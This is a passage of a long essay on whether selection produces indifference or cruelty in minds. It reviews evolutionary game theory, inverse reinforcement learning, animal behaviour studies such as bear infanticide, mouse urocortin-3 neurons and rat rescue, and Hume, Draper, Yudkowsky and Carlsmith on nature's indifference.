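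Selection favours a κ equal to the probability that an agent meets its own type minus the probability that an agent of another type meets that first type. This difference is 0 if partners meet at random, 1 if each type meets only itself, and 1/2 for full siblings who inherit their preferences from their parents. It plays the same role as relatedness in Hamilton's rule, but it also covers people who got their values from the same teacher or religion.

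The prisoner's dilemma shows what κ does. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect, and the payoffs to the first are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

A selfish agent always defects, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Suppose instead that the agent is a *Homo moralis* and expects its partner to cooperate. If it cooperates too, its utility is 3, because the partner is already acting the same way. If it defects, its utility is 5(1 − κ) + 1κ, or 5 − 4κ. It therefore cooperates when

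3 ≥ 5 − 4κ, or κ ≥ 1/2.

Against a defector, cooperating gives 0(1 − κ) + 3κ, or 3κ, and defecting gives 1. The agent cooperates when

3κ ≥ 1, or κ ≥ 1/3.

An agent with κ between 1/3 and 1/2 cooperates with defectors and exploits cooperators. Cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by 2 against a cooperator but only by 1 against a defector. The moral term is the same in both cases: 3 if everyone cooperates and 1 if everyone defects. A person who behaved like this would seem perverse, which suggests that *Homo moralis* is not much like an ordinary decent human being.

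These thresholds apply to an agent that must pick one option for certain. In a working-paper version of *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2012) also let agents randomise. They use the payoffs above with 2 added to each, and this addition doesn't affect behaviour. A population of such agents always defects if κ is 1/4 or less and always cooperates if κ is 2/3 or more. Between those values, cooperation rises with κ. At κ = 1/2, the value for full siblings, each agent cooperates two thirds of the time.

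The reason selection favours this strange utility is fairly simple. Let *r* be the chance that a rare mutant meets another mutant. If mutants play *z* while everyone else plays *x*, a mutant's average payoff is

(1 − *r*) × (payoff of *z* against *x*) + *r* × (payoff of *z* against *z*).

This is the utility of a *Homo moralis* with κ = *r*. Members of such a population already choose whatever maximizes this sum, so a mutant whose choices yield a smaller sum earns less than they do.

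### Cooperation without sympathy

A *Homo moralis* gives up payoff, but not out of concern for its partner. Alger notes that it wouldn't react to news of how its partner was doing, whereas an altruist would be happier if the partner did well. So an agent can be indifferent to another's suffering, as the weak conclusion predicts, and still cooperate reliably. Such an agent will also be purely selfish towards strangers it meets at random.

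Altruism and *Homo moralis* only sometimes lead to the same behaviour. In the stag hunt, two hunters can each catch a hare alone, worth 1, or catch a stag together, worth, say, 4 to each. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Imagine a population of siblings who all hunt hares. An altruist has no reason to switch, because chasing a stag would lose her a hare and wouldn't help her brother. A *Homo moralis* with κ = 1/2 gets a utility of 1 from the hare and (1/2 × 0) + (1/2 × 4) = 2 from the stag, so he switches. Mutants who always chase stags also average 2 when half their partners are fellow mutants, so they can invade the hare-hunting altruists. Alger concludes that *Homo moralis* is more robust than altruism.

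Selection can still produce sympathy. It can favour real altruism when others can see an individual's preferences. Among relatives, Alger and Weibull found that the stable weight on the other's fitness is above relatedness when people work better together and below it when they compete. Alger suggests that families in Arctic regions, where people hunted whales together, may therefore have evolved to be more generous than families in farming societies. But the altruists in these models care about others' fitness, not their pain, so the models provide little evidence about concern for suffering as such.

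*Homo moralis* also does not fully describe people. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) points out that if the payoffs are money, such an agent cares only about outcomes, and that such preferences cannot explain several regularities in people's behavior in experiments.

### Rewards for a creature that has to learn

Unlike the fisherman and the prisoner, animals don't know exactly how every choice affects their payoff, so they must learn what to do from rewards such as the taste of food. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues investigated which rewards would give a learning agent the most fitness.

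For each candidate reward, the agent learned for a lifetime in a range of simulated environments, and its average fitness was recorded. The **optimal reward** is the one with the highest average. The candidates include a reward for fitness itself, so the optimal reward produces at least as much fitness on average as that one, and may produce more.

One environment has nine squares, arranged as three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and the agent, a bird, can see it only from the same square. Whenever the bird eats a worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird's fitness is the number of worms it eats in 10,000 steps. It plans its moves with a learned model of the world, but the model uses only what the bird can currently see, which is not all the bird needs to know.

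Simulated birds rewarded only for eating averaged about 1.1 worms. They got stuck because they expected food where they had found it before. Birds that moved at random averaged 60.5. The best reward that Singh and colleagues found gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing things the bird had not done recently. Birds with this reward averaged 408.7 worms, several hundred times as many as birds rewarded only for eating.

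In a second environment, food appeared in boxes only during the second half of the agent's life. The best reward function there made opening even empty boxes slightly rewarding, so agents practised while young and knew what to do when the food arrived.

The fitness-based reward failed because of the agents' limits. Singh and colleagues say it would be good enough for an agent that could perceive everything relevant and had long enough to learn in an unchanging world. They quote a similar conclusion from the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argued that an agent with a perfect understanding of the world would do best by wanting descendants, but that it helps any other agent to want things like food and sex.

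The birds show how large the gap between fitness and reward can be, but not that evolution will produce curiosity in particular. Singh and colleagues included only two ingredients in the search, eating and novelty, and chose novelty because they expected it to help. If they had included a reward for attacking other birds, in a world where attacks reliably led to worms, the search might well have kept it. Nell's theory of how predators come to enjoy the signs of pain describes a similar process. A reward for looking after small, noisy creatures could be selected for the same reason if most of them were the agent's own young.

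### How far the assumptions hold

Most of the economic models assume that agents reach an equilibrium, in which neither would gain by its own standards from changing what it does. This is a strong assumption for animals such as bears. A stability test also shows only whether a preference would survive once it was common, not how it became common. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* argues that real predictions require a model that follows the whole mix of preferences over time.

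The models usually have a single, unchanging game, whereas an animal brings the same temperament to fights, courtship and parenthood. *Smart Transformations* (2015) lets ways of valuing payoffs compete across a class of games, and finds that maximising one's own payoff can be unstable there under simple assumptions about what agents know. Alger adds that preferences still guide an agent in situations its ancestors never met. A spiteful fisherman who moved to a whaling village would still be spiteful, and so would his descendants until selection changed their preferences.

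The two players also usually have the same options. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* notes that almost all the stability concepts in this literature assume symmetric games within a single population. Such games can describe two males fighting over food, but not a wolf hunting a deer, since the two never switch roles. The paper also considers several populations, and finds that which preferences are stable depends on the number of populations and the definition of stability. So the models that economists understand best don't cover predation, which causes much of the killing in premise 1.

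More recent theory lets agents choose their partners. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023, since revised), preferences determine both how agents play and whom they pair up with. Selfish preferences can fail, and so can "efficient" ones, which aim at the largest total for the pair. Agents with efficient preferences can sustain cooperation that benefits them jointly, but they don't care which of them gets the larger share, even though selection favors the one who gets it.

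Alger and Weibull's result holds whether agents inherit preferences from their parents or pick them up from other people, so these models can also cover cultural transmission. The result requires that preferences which bring higher payoffs spread faster. That assumption is often doubtful for human values, because people also copy celebrities and join celibate religious orders.

Finally, none of these agents can reconsider what it wants. The fisherman can work out the best way to make his rival worse off, but he can't feel ashamed of wanting to or decide to become a different sort of person. Humans sometimes do, and a mind that could rewrite its own preferences might change itself more thoroughly. Selection would still act on the resulting preferences, but the agent would not have inherited all of them.

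## Inferring what an animal or agent wants from what it does

Economists specified the preferences of the agents in the economic models, but anyone who uses premise 3 has to infer the bear's preferences from what it does. Philosophers and computer scientists have studied this kind of inference, and both have found that many different preferences fit the same behaviour.

### The frog and the fly

A frog snaps at any small dark thing that moves past it. In a pond this is nearly always an insect, but the frog will also snap at a lead pellet rolled past it and ignore a dead fly lying in front of it. We could say that it wants flies, moving specks, or food, or even that it wants fitness, since snapping spread because it helped frogs reproduce. All four answers predict the same behavior in the pond.

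We can't use the pellet to decide whether the frog wants specks or flies. The frog got what it wanted if it wants specks, and made a mistake if it wants flies. To tell which, we would already have to know how good the frog is at getting what it wants.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks we credit creatures with beliefs and desires because doing so helps us predict them. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) illustrates his view with a bear that hibernates *as if* it believed cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps us guess what bears will do as the climate changes. On this view, if "wants specks" and "wants flies but has poor eyesight" predict the frog equally well, there may be no further fact about which is right.

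Other philosophers hoped that evolution would supply that fact. In their teleological theories, what a mental state represents depends at least partly on biological functions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains. Snapping spread among frogs because it caught flies, so perhaps the signal in the frog's brain represents flies. Jerry Fodor objected in 1990 that this doesn't follow. Where every moving speck is a fly, an ancestor that snapped at specks ate as well as one that snapped at flies, so selection could not have favoured one over the other.

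Ruth Millikan answers by looking at the parts of the frog that use the signal. The tongue and stomach benefit the frog only when what it catches is food, so she concludes that the signal is about food. This answer is definite, but it implies that the frog represents food even though it can't tell food from a lead pellet. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts to answer Fodor's objection and reports a consensus that none is convincing. It describes Millikan's as one of the two best, but still not fully successful.

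Premise 3 has the same problem. Even if we know that killing cubs brought male bears more offspring, we can't infer whether a male wants to mate, to eat or to get rid of an unfamiliar smell if these outcomes occurred together in his ancestors' forests.

The philosopher Samir Okasha asks when biologists may treat an organism as an agent with a goal. According to a review of his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his main condition is "unity of purpose". The organism's traits must work towards a single end, much as a person's beliefs and desires must be consistent before we can use them to explain her actions. Unlike genes and groups, organisms usually meet this condition. A mouse with the *t*-allele meets it less well, because that allele spreads at the expense of the mouse's other genes.

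But the single end in Okasha's account is fitness, and a frog can pass his test without wanting fitness or anything else. Biologists can use the test to decide when it is reasonable to ask what a trait is for, but not to learn what the animal wants. In *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), Okasha later considered how literally to take such talk. The subtitle lists three options: objective fact, anthropomorphic bias or valuable heuristic.

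### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Computer scientists ran into the frog problem when they tried to write programs that learn a person's aims by watching. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer chooses a **reward function**, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. The program then learns to collect as much reward as possible by finding a good **policy**, a rule for choosing actions. **Inverse reinforcement learning** tries to infer the reward function from the policy.

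Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng (a computer scientist, not the economist who wrote about animal suffering) introduced the problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* in 2000. One intended use was to find out what reward a natural system is pursuing. They found that any given policy is optimal under many different reward functions. The extreme case is a constant reward. As *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) points out, if an agent gets the same reward whatever it does, everything it does is optimal. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin, but only as a rule of thumb.

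Ruling out constant rewards still leaves plenty of ambiguity about what an animal wants. To use invented numbers, one male bear might get a reward of 10 for mating and nothing for killing a cub. Another might get 6 for killing the cub and 4 for mating with its mother afterwards, but lose the 6 if the season ends and he hasn't mated.

| | First bear | Second bear |
|---|---|---|
| Kills the cub and mates with the mother | 0 + 10 = 10 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
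| Kills the cub and doesn't mate | 0 | 6 − 6 = 0 |
| Leaves the cub alone and doesn't mate | 0 | 0 |

Every course of action has the same total for both bears, so they will make the same choices in any forest. Computer scientists call the difference between their rewards **potential shaping**. It assigns a number, the potential, to each situation and adds any change in potential to the agent's reward as the agent moves from one situation to the next. Here the potential is 6 while the cub is dead and the male has not yet mated, and 0 otherwise. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that, in a standard model of choice, if we know how the world works and how much the agent discounts the future, its behaviour determines its reward except for a difference of this kind.

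The second bear doesn't enjoy killing in the way the strong conclusion requires, because the 6 he gets from it is reward for the mating, received early. If he kept the 6 whether or not he mated, he would also kill cubs when he had no chance of mating, and we could observe this.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that behaviour also leaves open any reward attached to situations that never arise. A male bear never gets to choose between a cub that dies in pain and a cub that vanishes, so his behaviour can't show which he would prefer, and we would need to know that to call him cruel.

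Behavior is also ambiguous when actions have uncertain results. Suppose that killing a cub leads to mating half the time. One male values mating at 10 and the attack itself at 0, so an attack is worth 5 to him on average. Another male values the attack itself at 5, whether or not it leads to mating. As long as those odds hold, the two males behave identically. If they moved to a place where females never come back into heat early, an attack would be worth nothing to the first male but still worth 5 to the second.

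In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved how serious this ambiguity can be. They studied the three models of behaviour that researchers use most, one in which the agent chooses perfectly and two in which its choices are partly random. If the agent fits one of the partly random models and the observer uses that model, the inferred reward ranks every possible policy correctly, so the ambiguity does no harm while the agent's environment stays the same. But if the effects of actions change even slightly, some pairs of rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well are as far apart as Skalse and Abate's measure allows. The same thing happens if the agent becomes more or less patient.

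This is awkward for premise 4, which carries what we learn about bears over to minds that live in very different surroundings.

### Mistakes make it worse

All these results assume that the observer knows roughly how the agent turns wants into actions. But animals and people make systematic mistakes as well as random ones. A fox that kills every hen may want them all dead, or it may want only a meal and fail to stop killing once it has one.

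Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put this in mathematical form. They describe an agent as a pair made up of a reward function *R* and a **planner** *p*. The planner takes in a reward function and produces a policy, and it contains all the agent's intelligence, biases and mistakes. We observe the policy *p*(*R*), and the task is to recover *p* and *R* from it.

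Without assumptions about the planner, any reward is compatible with the observed policy, because it can be paired with a planner that produces that policy whatever reward it receives. Armstrong and Mindermann rightly call the proof trivial, but the result holds even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, so more observation can't help.

Three pairs fit any policy, including the male bear's:

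| Planner | Reward | What the bear would be like |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the most immediate reward | 1 for whatever the bear does, 0 for anything else | He wants exactly what he does |
| Takes the action with the least immediate reward | −1 for whatever the bear does, 0 for anything else | He hates everything he does |
| Ignores reward and follows the policy | 0 for everything | He wants nothing |

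Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't solve this problem. They measure the complexity of a thing by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and write this as *K*.

1. Take any pair that fits the policy, including the true one. A program for the pair becomes a program for the policy if we add a short instruction to feed the reward to the planner. So *K*(policy) is at most *K*(true pair) plus a small number.
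2. A program for the policy becomes a program for any pair in the table if we add a few lines. For the first, the lines say "give 1 for doing what the policy does, and pick the action with the highest number". So *K*(table pair) is at most *K*(policy) plus a small number.
3. Together these mean that each pair in the table is at most slightly more complex than the true pair, and it may be much simpler.

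Reversing both the true planner *p* and the true reward *R* also leaves the behaviour unchanged. The inverted planner −*p* reverses the sign of any reward it receives and then plans as *p* would. When it is given −*R*, the two minus signs cancel, so (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*). The reversed pair takes only a couple more symbols to describe, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish an agent that wants something from one that wants the opposite and is systematically bad at getting it.

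Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge a loophole in the proof. "Small" depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the true pair is one character long. They argue that no reasonable language is like this. They also conjecture that the true pair for a human is much more complex than the ones in the table, because it has to include every detail of human bias, such as why irrelevant numbers sway people more when they are pricing chocolate than wine. This is less convincing for a frog, whose mistakes may be few and simple.

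Mistaken guesses could be harmful. If a program has to act on somebody's behalf without knowing their reward function, then whatever it does, its choice is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function.

Nobody seriously believes that a bear hates everything it does, and Armstrong and Mindermann agree. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and that these judgements often match. They conclude that people must share assumptions that did not come from observation or a preference for simplicity. They call these **normative assumptions**. One is that creatures are usually better than chance at getting what they want.

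We can't get this assumption from evolution. Selection would not weed out the inverted bear, who plans against his own wants, because he does the same things as the ordinary bear and so leaves as many cubs. If we reject him, it has to be because of what we know about brains or what we mean by wanting.

### Four motives for killing a cub

In practice, nobody has to consider every possible reward. For the male bear and the cub, four motives are plausible, and we would expect to observe different things under each.

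| Motive | What we would expect |
|---|---|
| Food | He eats the cub, attacks more when he is hungry, and does so at any time of year |
| Mating with the mother | He attacks in the mating season, stays near the mother afterwards, and ignores orphaned cubs |
| A triggered attack | He goes for anything that runs or smells unfamiliar, with or without a mother nearby |
| The cub's suffering | He prefers a cub that cries and struggles, draws out the attack, and loses interest if the cub dies quickly |

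The Swedish research does not show which of these four motives drives a male to kill. The records of mothers who mated again, and the genetic evidence about who fathered the next litter, show what he gains by killing. They would look the same with any of the four motives, provided he was there to mate when the mother was ready.

Some of the observations also fit more than one explanation. A male who killed in order to mate might still eat the cub, since the meat is there. Cries might attract a bear who has learned that they come before food. The orphaned cub is a better test, because a male who only wants to mate with the mother has no reason to attack it. Researchers could approximate this test with a moving dummy that carries a strange cub's scent. If males attacked the dummy outside the mating season, with no female nearby, a triggered attack would seem a much more likely explanation than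 a wish to mate.

We also have to assume something about how far ahead a bear looks. If a male can't connect an attack today with mating a day or two later, he isn't killing in order to mate, even if his attacks closely match the mating season. An observer who overestimates his patience will infer the wrong motive. Skalse and Abate's theorem about patience covers the general form of this problem.

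The fourth motive has the least support, partly because hardly anyone has looked for it. But the other three explain the killings without it, so we have no reason to believe in it.

### Male mice and strange pups

Researchers have run experiments of this kind with mice to study why a male switches from attacking pups to caring for them. Vom Saal found that the switch happens about three weeks after mating. *Mating-induced prolactin surge is not required for subsequent neurogenesis in male mice* puts the delay at about two weeks and says that its cause is unknown. *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals* (Bales, Finnerty-Haggerty and colleagues, 2026) reports that males who live with a pregnant female attack pups less during the pregnancy and not at all after the birth.

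Scent helps trigger virgin male mice to attack pups. Mice detect pheromones with the vomeronasal organ, a structure in the nose. Virgin males attack pups less if researchers destroy this organ or disable a gene it needs to work, and disabling the gene also makes them look after pups more. But Bales and colleagues describe an experiment in which males attacked only when something had both the scent and the shape of a pup.

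In *Urocortin-3 neurons in the mouse perifornical area promote infant-directed neglect and aggression*, Autry, Wu and colleagues (2021) then looked for the brain cells involved. They let mice interact with pups and afterwards checked which neurons had switched on a gene called *Fos*, a sign of recent activity. A group of neurons in the hypothalamus that make the hormone urocortin-3 were active after virgin males attacked pups, but not after mice fought other males, defended a nest, killed prey, ate or underwent stress.

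This is strong evidence against two of the motives. If a male attacked pups because he was hungry, we would expect the same neurons to be active when he hunts or eats. If he were just an aggressive animal, we would expect them to be active when he fights an adult. (*Fos* is a crude measure and can miss brief activity, so the absence of a signal is weaker evidence than its presence.)

Autry and colleagues also used a light-sensitive protein to silence the urocortin-3 neurons in eight infanticidal males, and compared them with six controls. With the light on, fewer of the eight attacked pups, and those that did took longer to start. The effect lasted into the next day, after the light was off. The males still fought adult intruders as before and spent as long investigating the pups, but they did not start caring for them.

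The males in that last result went from hostility to indifference. They stopped attacking the pups but only sniffed them and then did nothing, so in mice, ceasing to attack and starting to care are separate steps. When Autry and colleagues stimulated the same neurons in virgin females, which normally tend pups, the females collected fewer pups and spent less time with them. Most neglected the pups without attacking them, though three rattled their tails, a sign of aggression.

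Other cells inhibit the attack. Activating a central part of the medial preoptic area, a region important for parental care in both sexes, makes virgin males less infanticidal, and damaging that part makes them more so. In fathers, activating a pathway into that region from the amygdalohippocampal area makes attacks on pups more common again. So fathers can still kill pups, but other activity in their brains suppresses the behavior.

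All this tells us much more about the male mouse than anybody knows about the male bear. His attack depends on a particular scent and shape, uses cells that his other fights don't, and can stop without any change in his general temper. It fits a triggered attack well. But we still can't say what it is like for him, if it is like anything. Stimulating the fibres of these neurons in different places produced neglect, repulsion and aggression. A male might attack pups because he finds them unpleasant and wants them gone, which is a motive, though not a wish for them to suffer. (Whether he finds the attack rewarding is a separate question.)

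### Rats that open the door

We should judge apparent kindness by the same standard. In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason shut a rat in a clear tube and put the tube in an arena with the rat's cage-mate. The free rat could open the tube by pushing the door. Over repeated sessions most free rats learned to do this, while few learned to open a tube that was empty or held a toy rat. The researchers concluded that their companions' distress motivated the free rats.

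A simpler explanation is that rats like company. Bartal's group tested this by having the trapped rat come out into a separate compartment, and the free rats still opened the door. In 2014 Alan Silberberg and his colleagues tested the idea again and came to the opposite conclusion, because rats learned to open the door when it gave them contact with the other rat, but not when it had never done so. A rat that has often opened a door for company may keep opening it for a while out of habit.

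The order of the tests therefore matters. If a rat learns to free another without ever having gained contact by doing so, it can't be doing it for company. But the trapped rat may be making unpleasant noises that the free rat wants to stop. To test for this, researchers could give the free rat an easy way to leave. If it left, it probably wanted to escape the noise, and if it stayed and opened the door, concern for the other rat would be more likely.

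The same standard of evidence should apply to kind and cruel behaviour. Anyone who dismisses the rats' apparent sympathy because they may have opened the door for company should also dismiss the bear's apparent malice because it may have bitten the cub for a chance to mate. Anyone who accepts opening the door as proof of sympathy should accept biting the cub as proof of malice. People often apply the stricter standard to whichever behaviour they would rather not find in nature.

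### Narrowing the possibilities

Observing an agent in different environments makes it much easier to infer what it wants, provided we know how it plans. Amin and Singh showed that if an experimenter can put a perfectly rational agent in any environment, a small number of well-chosen environments will remove the ambiguity that comes from having seen too little of its behaviour. The remaining ambiguity is harmless. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that in its setting, two rewards lead to the same behaviour in every task only if they differ by a constant, which only moves the zero point of the scale.

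Observing different agents can substitute for observing one agent in different environments. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) finds that in one simple class of problems, watching two agents with the same reward but different degrees of patience is enough to determine that reward up to a constant. The two bears in the table of rewards illustrate why, since a patient bear and an impatient one would respond differently to 6 now and 4 later than to 10 later. An observer can sometimes predict behaviour in a new environment without knowing the reward exactly. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that this is possible if the environments already observed differ enough in how actions lead to results.

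Interventions matter because an agent's beliefs can be as ambiguous as its wants. Bellot and colleagues imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned that treatment A works for 60% of patients and treatment B for 40%. Now suppose that all the patients take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the disease that agree on everything the AI has seen. In one, A will now work for 80% of patients and B for 20%, while in the other, A will work for 40% and B for 80%. We know this AI wants to help as many patients as possible, because those are its instructions, but we still can't predict which treatment it will choose.

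They also prove that an observer can rule out some decisions, and that this is easier if the new condition was already common in the old data. But they show that no one can tell from behaviour alone whether an AI believes its decisions are harmful. This limits what anyone can conclude about indifference, because an agent that does harm may give the harm no weight or may not know it is doing any.

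Some recent methods look more promising. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) reports almost perfect success at inferring simulated agents' motivations from their movements, but less than 50% success at inferring their belief systems. Such scores depend on having a set of possible answers to choose from, and for a wild animal, drawing up that set is a large part of the work. The paper suggests asking agents to explain their choices, which might help with people and chatbots but not with wild animals. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) does not assume that agents plan in any particular way. It learns the connection between behaviour and goals from examples in which the goals are already known, but nobody can supply such examples for a wild animal.

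Studying internal mechanisms can help distinguish between explanations when behaviour alone can't, as the work on urocortin-3 neurons did for hunger and general aggression, but the results still need interpretation. A neuron that is active during attacks on pups might encode a desire to attack, a dislike of the smell or just a command to move the jaw. Researchers decide between these by looking at what else the neuron does and what happens when they silence it, which requires assumptions about how brains usually work.

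Those assumptions are best stated openly, because results can depend heavily on them. Skalse and Abate found that an observer who assumes an agent is perfectly rational may infer the wrong reward if the agent departs from perfect rationality in any way. It is safer to assume only that the agent is more likely to take better actions, because the observer can then still identify the best policy as long as the agent takes the best action more often than any other. But no standard model is robust to mistakes about the agent's patience or how its world works.

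Inferring what the frog wants depends on an assumption about its eyesight. If other tests show that it can tell a pellet from a fly, and it still snaps at both, it is reasonable to say that it wants moving specks. If it can't tell them apart, its snapping at the pellet shows something about its eyesight but nothing about what it wants.

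## What nature's indifference implies about other minds

Even if we knew exactly what a bear wants, we would need a reason to expect other minds to want the same. The reason given in Premise 4 is that other minds under similar selection will value the same things. People who find this obvious often have in mind the indifference of nature as a whole, which Herzog spoke of. They draw conclusions from it both about a mind that might have made nature and about the minds that evolved in it, which are very different subjects. The argument about a maker is easier to make, because a maker would be responsible for everything in nature, including the wasp and the caterpillar, while a bear is responsible only for what it does.

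### A mind behind nature

In Part XI of David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), the sceptic Philo suggests that whatever caused the universe might be perfectly good, perfectly malicious, divided between goodness and malice, or neither good nor malicious. He rejects perfect goodness and perfect malice because the world contains both happiness and misery. He rejects a divided cause because nature follows the same laws everywhere, and two opposed powers would presumably disrupt each other's work. He concludes that the cause of the universe most probably cares no more about good and ill than about heat and cold.

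The same evidence therefore counts against a cruel creator as well as a kind one. *Skeptical Demonism* takes up Philo's challenge and applies the same test to perfect malice as to perfect goodness. A creator who wanted animals to suffer could have left out play, sleep and the pleasure of eating. The claim that a malicious creator includes pleasures so that losing them will hurt needs just as much support as the parallel excuses that believers make for a good God.

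Darwin came close to Philo's conclusion without accepting it. In a letter to the botanist Asa Gray of 22 May 1860, six months after *On the Origin of Species* appeared, he wrote that there seemed to him "too much misery in the world". He could not persuade himself that a good and all-powerful God had deliberately created wasps to feed inside living caterpillars, or cats to play with mice. But he also could not believe that the universe, and especially human nature, came from "brute force". He was inclined to think that the laws of nature were designed and that the details, good or bad, were left to chance. This did not satisfy him, and he compared people speculating about the question to a dog speculating on the mind of Newton.

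If Darwin's compromise is right, we can infer little from the wasp about what the designer wanted, just as we cannot infer from the rules of chess that their inventor wanted anyone to lose a bishop.

The philosopher Paul Draper turned Philo's suggestion into an argument about probabilities in a 1989 article, *Pain and Pleasure: An Evidential Problem for Theists*. His **hypothesis of indifference** is that neither the nature nor the condition of sentient beings on Earth results from kind or malicious acts by any nonhuman person. This allows for gods who are indifferent to those beings. Draper compares the hypothesis with theism, the view that an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good person created the universe, and asks which gives us more reason to expect the pain and pleasure we find.

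Much pain and pleasure helps animals to survive and reproduce. A burn hurts, so an animal pulls away from the fire, and food tastes good to an animal that needs it. The hypothesis of indifference makes this unsurprising, because feelings are then part of the body, like lungs, and most parts of the body are useful. It also makes useless pain unsurprising, such as the pain of an animal trapped in a forest fire, because nobody is there to stop it. A perfectly good creator would need a moral reason for permitting each of these pains, and theism gives us no reason to expect moral purposes to match biological ones so closely. *Draper on Pain and Pleasure* explains that Draper compared his argument to Darwin's case against special creation. Darwin argued that natural selection accounts for facts such as the geographical distribution of species much better than the separate creation of each species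 does.

Draper answered three theodicies, which are proposed explanations of why a good God might allow suffering. Howard-Snyder (1994), in *Theism, The Hypothesis of Indifference, and the Biological Role of Pain*, argued that each of Draper's reasons fails. Peter van Inwagen argued that, for all we know, any world with complex animals and regular laws would contain about as much suffering as ours, so we cannot say how surprising this suffering would be if God existed. *Defending the Hypothesis of Indifference* defends Draper against van Inwagen and another critic, William Alston.

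Whoever is right about God, Draper's hypothesis does not support premise 4. The hypothesis is that no kind or malicious person was responsible for the way animals are, so it does not describe a mind that other minds might resemble. Skeptic quotes Richard Dawkins's description of the universe as having "no evil and no good, nothing but blind pitiless indifference". In *God's utility function*, Dawkins (1995) explains that genes "don't care about suffering, because they don't care about anything". A person who ignores a scream is indifferent in a way that a gene cannot be, because the person could have cared.

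Draper's argument even gives us a reason not to expect animals to be indifferent. If feelings tend to help animals reproduce, then a mother whose young need her should often feel attached to them. This attachment can evolve without anyone caring about the animals.

### Distrust of nature and of intelligence

Yudkowsky's *An Alien God* treats natural selection as the nearest thing to a creator that science has found. It is a strange creator, because foxes seem designed to catch rabbits and rabbits seem designed to escape foxes. No engineer would build a toaster with one part that sends electricity to the coils and another that blocks it. Yudkowsky explains that there are as many "evolutions" as breeding populations, and nobody coordinates them.

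He also points out that some suffering could be avoided with little or no loss of reproductive fitness. A wasp that already paralyses a caterpillar could anaesthetise it too. Old elephants starve when their last set of teeth falls out, and since they will not breed again, a painless death would not mean fewer offspring. A human negotiator could easily win these concessions, but with evolution there is "no one to argue with", and a trait does not spread just because it is kind and harmless.

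The elephant is a good example of indifference but a poor example of selection favouring cruelty. Its pain is a by-product of hunger, which selection favoured because it usually keeps elephants alive. Nothing removed the hunger when it stopped being useful. Yudkowsky does not think that creatures resemble the process that made them. *Thou Art Godshatter* notes that nobody even had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the 20th century.

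Carlsmith calls Yudkowsky's outlook **deep atheism**, meaning a fundamental mistrust of nature and of intelligence on its own. A deep atheist shares the shallow atheist's disbelief in God, but also doubts other things that people trust, without checking, to turn out well, such as traditions, institutions and the wisdom of very clever beings.

Carlsmith explains this mistrust partly by what we should expect before looking at the evidence. If a good God made everything, we can expect things to be good even when we cannot see how. If not, goodness is just one of a great many ways things could be. Shaking a box of sand is unlikely to produce a sandcastle, and just as unlikely to produce something actively horrible, so we would naturally expect nature to be blank, neither good nor bad.

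Carlsmith himself says this argument is far from rigorous. It depends on what we value, since a box of sand would satisfy someone who wants only the absence of suffering. It also stops mattering once we have evidence. Most arrangements of atoms are not cars, but that is no reason to doubt that there is a car in the drive. Similarly, once we have watched a mother bear with her cubs, it is irrelevant that a random arrangement of atoms would be unlikely to care about cubs.

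Mistrust of intelligence rests on the idea, which LeCun and Zador share, that a mind's intelligence does not determine what it wants. Some philosophers disagree. They think reason can discover moral truths, as it discovers mathematical ones. Carlsmith points out that if discovering these truths changed what a mind wanted, we should expect intelligent aliens and AI systems to come to agree with us about morality, whatever selection had first made them want. On a weaker version of the view, they would recognise the moral truths but not care about them. Yudkowsky does not expect either version to help. In Carlsmith's summary of his view, mind is "just Nature, organized and amplified".

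Nature's indifference is a reason not to assume that other minds will be good, which is much weaker than a reason to think they will be bad. Carlsmith explains goodness by saying that humans evolved hearts that respond to the world around them, including to pleasure, love and friendship as well as sex and power. A deep atheist can therefore accept that selection has produced caring creatures without assuming that it always will.

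In the last essay of the series, Carlsmith agrees that death, suffering and the brutality of nature are enough to break some kinds of trust in the universe. But he thinks we should decide case by case what to trust and for what purpose, and he is less sure than some deep atheists that there are no moral truths to discover. He adds that trust is only one attitude among several. You can distrust a bear enough to carry bear spray without seeing its eyes as dead, and parents love five-year-olds whom they would never trust with the family finances.

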